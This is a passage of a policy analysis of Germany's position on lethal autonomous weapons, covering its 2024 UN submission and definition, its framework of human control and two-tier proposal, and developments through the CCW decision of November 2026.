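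The ethical ground for prohibition covered more weapons than Germany's proposal, which would ban those that cannot comply with IHL. A weapon that identifies enemy soldiers by sensor might comply with IHL and still be unacceptable to those who object to machines targeting people. States remained divided on this. In Geneva in August 2024, several delegations asked for a ban on such weapons, as recorded by in den Bosch. A year later, the Geneva draft still did not include one, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*.

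The main political statement in the Summary, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, is a "strong commitment to work with urgency" for "an international legal instrument". It does not specify a forum, so either a protocol to the CCW or a treaty negotiated in New York would fulfil it. States and national Red Cross societies could later sign a pledge with almost the same wording at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. That pledge also left the choice of forum open, promising work "in all relevant fora".

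Austria invited the states in Vienna to associate themselves with the Summary's "key points", according to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*. Whether Germany did so is unconfirmed. Germany praised the conference in its May reply without mentioning the Summary, but it might easily have left out its endorsement if it had given one.

An endorsement would have shown that Germany supported new legal rules and considered them urgent. It would not have bound Germany to anything or implied a preference for the General Assembly. If Germany did not endorse the text, it may have objected to the ethical clause or been unwilling to endorse a text it had not negotiated. It could hardly have been rejecting a treaty as such, because it asked for one in writing on 23 May. The joint statement of September 2025 is firmer evidence of what Germany would support, because Germany is on the list of states and the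 text specifies the CCW as the forum for negotiations.

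## Germany's submission to the UN Secretary-General

On 23 May 2024, three weeks after the Vienna conference, Germany sent the UN Secretary-General its views on autonomous weapons. The reply is about three pages long but is the fullest public account of the German position since the 2021 working paper with France. Germany defined the weapons it wants to prohibit, explained how humans should keep control of the others and proposed a new protocol to the CCW. The definition is very narrow, which makes Germany's proposals for weapons outside it especially important.

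### How the Secretary-General's report came about

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked states for their views on 1 February 2024 and promised to post on its website any replies that missed the 25 May deadline. The UN General Assembly published the report as document A/79/88, dated 1 July 2024. The Secretary-General wrote about 15 of its 179 pages, and in most of those he summarised the replies without naming governments, attributing views to "several States" or "many States". The views of individual governments are in the annexes.

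Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) counts 58 submissions from states, groups of states and intergovernmental organisations. Thirty-five supported negotiating a binding instrument, and 27 considered the CCW the preferable or an appropriate forum. Germany's submission took both positions. Only 12 submissions mentioned a need to prohibit weapons that target people, a subject Germany did not address.

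Germany wrote that it had sponsored the 2023 resolution because the GGE had to deliver results and there could be "no further delay". Austria attached the Vienna Chair's Summary to its own reply, with a list of the 20 states that had associated themselves with the text by then. Germany is not on the list, but it may have joined later, since the number had risen to 32 by August, according to Automated Decision Research.

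### What Germany means by a lethal autonomous weapon

A weapon has to meet four conditions to count as a lethal autonomous weapons system under the German definition:

- Once activated, it can identify, select and track targets and apply force to them.
- It acts outside human control and a responsible chain of command.
- It does not allow any further human intervention.
- It can set its own objectives, or change its original programme or mission framework, without any human being able to validate this.

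Most definitions, including the one SIPRI gives as the common description, include only the first condition. Germany's second condition concerns the organisation around the weapon as much as the weapon itself, since an officer who orders a launch and is responsible for it is already part of a chain of command. The third excludes any weapon that a human can still stop. The fourth excludes any weapon that stays within its assigned task, no matter how freely it chooses targets within that task.

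Germany linked the conditions with "in addition" and "and", so a weapon must meet all of them to fit the definition. Finland's reply contains a similar test, which includes the ability to set objectives without human validation.

Germany considers weapons that meet its definition incompatible with international law. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), by the Bundestag's research staff, states that lethal autonomous weapons do not violate international law in principle. This appears to contradict Germany's position, but the paper uses the broader, functional definition, which includes weapons that people can use lawfully.

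### Why Patriot is "automatic"

Germany wrote that air defence systems such as Patriot "can and must" be able to work without human intervention once activated. It classified them as automatic rather than autonomous, arguing that their algorithms are deterministic, while those of autonomous systems rely on probability calculations.

A deterministic algorithm always gives the same answer to the same input. In the simplest case, engineers specify the speed, height and course that mark an object as a missile, and the system checks each radar track against those values. A system that recognises tanks in camera images has instead learned from examples. It scores how closely the image resembles a tank and treats the object as a target if the score is high enough.

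Several other states made the same argument, according to the Secretary-General's summary. They added that these systems are defensive and that armies have used them for decades "without legal controversy".

Patriot would fall outside Germany's proposed prohibition even without the label "automatic". It fails two of the four conditions, because a crew under military command switches it on and it does not set its own objectives. The label makes more difference to the rules that Germany proposes for all other "weapons systems with autonomous functions", since it apparently exempts Patriot from those as well. *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (Fersen, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the government told parliament it distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond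 human control. Only the last group is to be prohibited.

### Three weapons under two definitions

The Red Cross, in its own submission, kept to the functional definition, under which an autonomous weapon applies force when its sensors find something that matches a general "target profile", whatever technology it uses. Fersen (2026) notes in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* that many systems already in service follow simple fixed rules.

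The Red Cross proposed banning only two kinds of weapon that its definition covers, those whose behaviour and effects the user cannot predict and limit, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest. The table applies both definitions to Patriot and to two imagined weapons.

| Weapon | Germany (2024) | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | Not a lethal autonomous weapon; "automatic" | Autonomous weapon; restricted |
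| Loitering munition that picks targets in an area set by a commander | Not a lethal autonomous weapon; regulated | Autonomous weapon; prohibited if it targets people or is unpredictable, otherwise restricted |
| System that rewrites its own mission | Prohibited if it meets the other conditions too | Autonomous weapon; prohibited as unpredictable |

Patriot matches what it detects to a target profile, in this case a missile's, so the Red Cross counts it as an autonomous weapon. Its use would have to be limited in place, time and number of engagements, and a human would have to be able to supervise it and step in as far as feasible.

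Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search 25 square kilometres for armoured vehicles for an hour, and jamming then cuts the radio link. The munition selects which vehicle to hit and nobody can stop it, so it meets Germany's first and third conditions. But a commander set its task and it cannot change that task, so Germany would regulate it. The Red Cross would probably do the same as long as the commander could foresee the effects and keep the munition away from civilians. If the munition searched for soldiers instead of vehicles, the Red Cross would prohibit it. Germany would still regulate it, because the 2024 definition does not distinguish between people and objects.

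The last system is sent to destroy radar stations, switches to attacking power plants without human instruction, and cannot be corrected. Both definitions cover it, but Germany's would no longer do so after a small design change, such as adding a command link through which an officer could veto the new mission.

### Objections to the definition

Fersen, a critic of the government's course, asks which device, built or planned, has all the features listed in a later German definition. The question applies equally to Germany's 2024 definition and the narrow French one, because an army has little use for a weapon that ignores its commanders. Any government could also claim to comply by naming an officer responsible for the weapon.

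One defence of the narrow definition is that treaties can usefully ban weapons before anyone has them. The CCW parties did this in 1995 with the protocol on blinding lasers, which China's submission cites as a model for prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Germany would also prohibit development, so the ban could take effect before companies and armies had invested in the technology. This defence is reasonable, but it does not address the weapons that armies are buying now. For those, Germany relies on its second tier, the regulation of weapons with autonomous functions. The narrow definition is acceptable if those regulations are strict and binding, but if they are voluntary, almost no real weapons will be subject to binding rules.

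The distinction between deterministic and probabilistic algorithms is harder to defend. An image-recognition network usually gives the same answer to the same image after its training has ended, so it can also be strictly deterministic. Radar, in turn, uses statistics to separate real echoes from noise. Germany probably has predictability in mind, since engineers can predict what a system with fixed rules will do more reliably than how a trained network will react to a scene unlike anything in its training data.

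That difference is one of degree, and a software update can shift it. If a manufacturer added machine learning to the target recognition of an air defence system, the system would apparently move from Germany's "automatic" category into the regulated one, even though it did the same job. Systems with fixed rules can also be unsafe, because they could mistake an airliner for a threat whenever it met their criteria. The Red Cross avoids these problems by asking whether the user can understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do.

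### The framework of human control

Germany wrote that humans must make "the decision over life and death". In its view, they can exercise control through a "framework of human control" without having to approve each target. The framework is a set of measures covering both the design of a weapon and its use, and Germany listed six elements of it.

Three of them apply mainly before an attack. Developers analyse the data and take steps against unintended bias. Operators receive training so that they can predict and explain the weapon's behaviour, which Germany treats as a matter of accountability. Predictability comes from rules of engagement and from the weapons review under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful.

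During an operation, a responsible chain of command keeps the weapon within limits on duration, area, types of target and scale. Technical safeguards such as self-destruction or self-deactivation enforce those limits if necessary. The sixth element, which applies after the operation, is a set of procedures for reporting incidents that may have violated IHL.

The loitering munition from the example could satisfy all six. Its commander would decide to attack armoured vehicles in a certain place for an hour, and the munition would choose the vehicle. A human would then have made the decision over life and death only if deciding on a category of targets is enough, and Germany's framework implies that it can be.

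Germany also wrote in the reply that humans have to be "continuously able to exercise control" over the weapons, which is stricter than the list. A munition without a radio link would meet this requirement if limits set beforehand count as control, but not if control means being able to intervene. Germany included self-destruction among the safeguards, which suggests that it expected some weapons to operate out of contact. The Bundestag's research staff treat lost links as a special problem, and their criteria for effective control include monitoring and a real possibility of intervening.

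### Two tiers and a protocol

Germany's proposal follows the two-tier approach. In the first tier, states would agree on a legally binding instrument prohibiting the development, fielding or deployment of lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In the second tier, they would agree on "a set of regulations" for weapons with autonomous functions, so that humans retain control at all times. Germany wanted both agreements to come out of the GGE.

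In its submission, Germany used the words "legally binding" only for the prohibition. It then called for an additional protocol to the CCW that "entails" this prohibition, without saying whether the protocol would also contain the regulations. The word "entails" allows for that. But Germany could also have accepted a binding ban on weapons that hardly exist and a voluntary code for the rest without contradicting its submission.

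The prohibition itself would add little to existing law. Germany described these weapons as "ipso facto prohibited", meaning that they are already unlawful because they cannot comply with IHL. A protocol would remove any dispute about this and explicitly extend the prohibition to developing them.

France was clearer than Germany about the second tier. It listed both prohibitions and regulations in the CCW protocol it wanted, which would make both binding. Its first tier was also wider, covering fully autonomous weapons and also those that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or have effects that nobody can limit, anticipate or control. France would therefore ban an unpredictable weapon even if it were under a proper chain of command, while Germany's definition would leave it in the second tier.

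Austria started from a definition much like the Red Cross's but dropped the word "lethal", because IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death. Any weapon it did not want to ban would have to remain under "meaningful human control", which requires understanding the weapon, assessing the surroundings and, where necessary, limiting the time, area, targets and number of engagements. These conditions resemble the German framework. The main difference is that Austria wanted prohibitions and regulations in one binding instrument by 2026, whereas Germany gave no date for a treaty.

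The Secretary-General repeated his call for a binding two-tier instrument by 2026. He went further than Germany by calling the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". In August 2026, shortly before the deadline, he and the president of the Red Cross renewed their joint call "with even greater urgency", PBS reported.

### From the 2025 reply to the Bundeswehr's AI concept

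Germany sent the Secretary-General another contribution on 11 April 2025, this time on military AI in general (Germany, 2025). Germany kept the framework of human control and called it a necessary condition for any weapon to comply with IHL. It added that control means "not only technical control but also an element of judgment". The framework now consisted of "technologically possible" steps that set boundaries for the algorithm. The qualification "technologically possible" recalls the exceptions in the 2021 paper with France.

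Germany's submission did not repeat its definition, the argument about Patriot or the proposal for a protocol. These omissions are weak evidence that Germany had changed its mind, because the subject was broader than autonomous weapons and Germany pointed to the GGE as the forum for those. It reported that it was coordinating the positions of several states in the GGE through a "two-tier group", and it wanted the GGE to fulfil its mandate, preferably by the end of 2025. It also stressed that states must not hamper technological progress.

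BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's AI concept in force since 9 April 2026, gives a different definition. In a footnote agreed with the Foreign Office, the ministry describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one intended primarily to use lethal force "allein gegen Personen" (solely against persons). The weapon must also perceive its surroundings and its own state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

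The ministry's 2026 definition no longer mentions the ability to set objectives, so it is not narrower in every respect. However, a system that rewrites its own mission would meet the 2024 definition but not the 2026 one if it attacked only tanks or could not learn. Doubts about whether the 2024 definition covered real weapons apply more strongly to the 2026 definition.

The concept also states that human control is not the same as human interaction and that not every use of a weapon requires interaction. According to Fersen's quotation from it, the degree of involvement may be lower in air combat or at sea than in a city. Frank Sauer and his colleague Vanessa Vohs welcomed the document as up to date, while Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a German anti-militarist group, objected that it contains no clear restrictions. Much of the concept's position on human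 control was already implicit in the 2024 framework, which did not require anyone to approve individual targets either.

The ministry gave the journalist Eckert two examples, reported in *Autonome Waffen* (2026). In the first, which is close to the Patriot case, a human releases a ship's defences, which then fight off missiles, drones or attack boats on their own. In the second, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions to help rescue isolated soldiers, without further human interaction. This weapon fires at places where people are, and the need to react quickly to an incoming missile is no longer the justification. The ministry insisted that the decision to use force remains with humans but would not say which steps of an attack a human must decide.

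### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Human Rights Watch (2026) called the GGE's final report of September 2026 "significantly watered down", although a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules. Germany joined the consensus. Eckert reports that Germany had also argued in the Geneva talks that permanent, direct human control is unnecessary. This fits a reading of the 2024 reply that counts limits set in advance as control, and it shows that Germany wanted to keep flexibility in the second tier.

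At the review conference on 21 November, the CCW parties gave themselves two years to develop rules but did not decide whether these will be binding. A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

Press reports do not list Germany as an opponent of binding rules, and no public text of what it told the conference is known. Its written position was still that of May 2024. The decision therefore gave Germany the forum it wanted but not the legal force it had asked for.

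Two weeks earlier, the Bundestag's research staff had considered a binding protocol rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition. The legal scholar Marxsen (2026), however, argued in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that Germany should respond to the failure to agree on rules so far by pressing hard for international regulation, precisely because the Bundeswehr intends to use weapons with autonomous capabilities. Marxsen also argued that states still have to define what relevant human control means.
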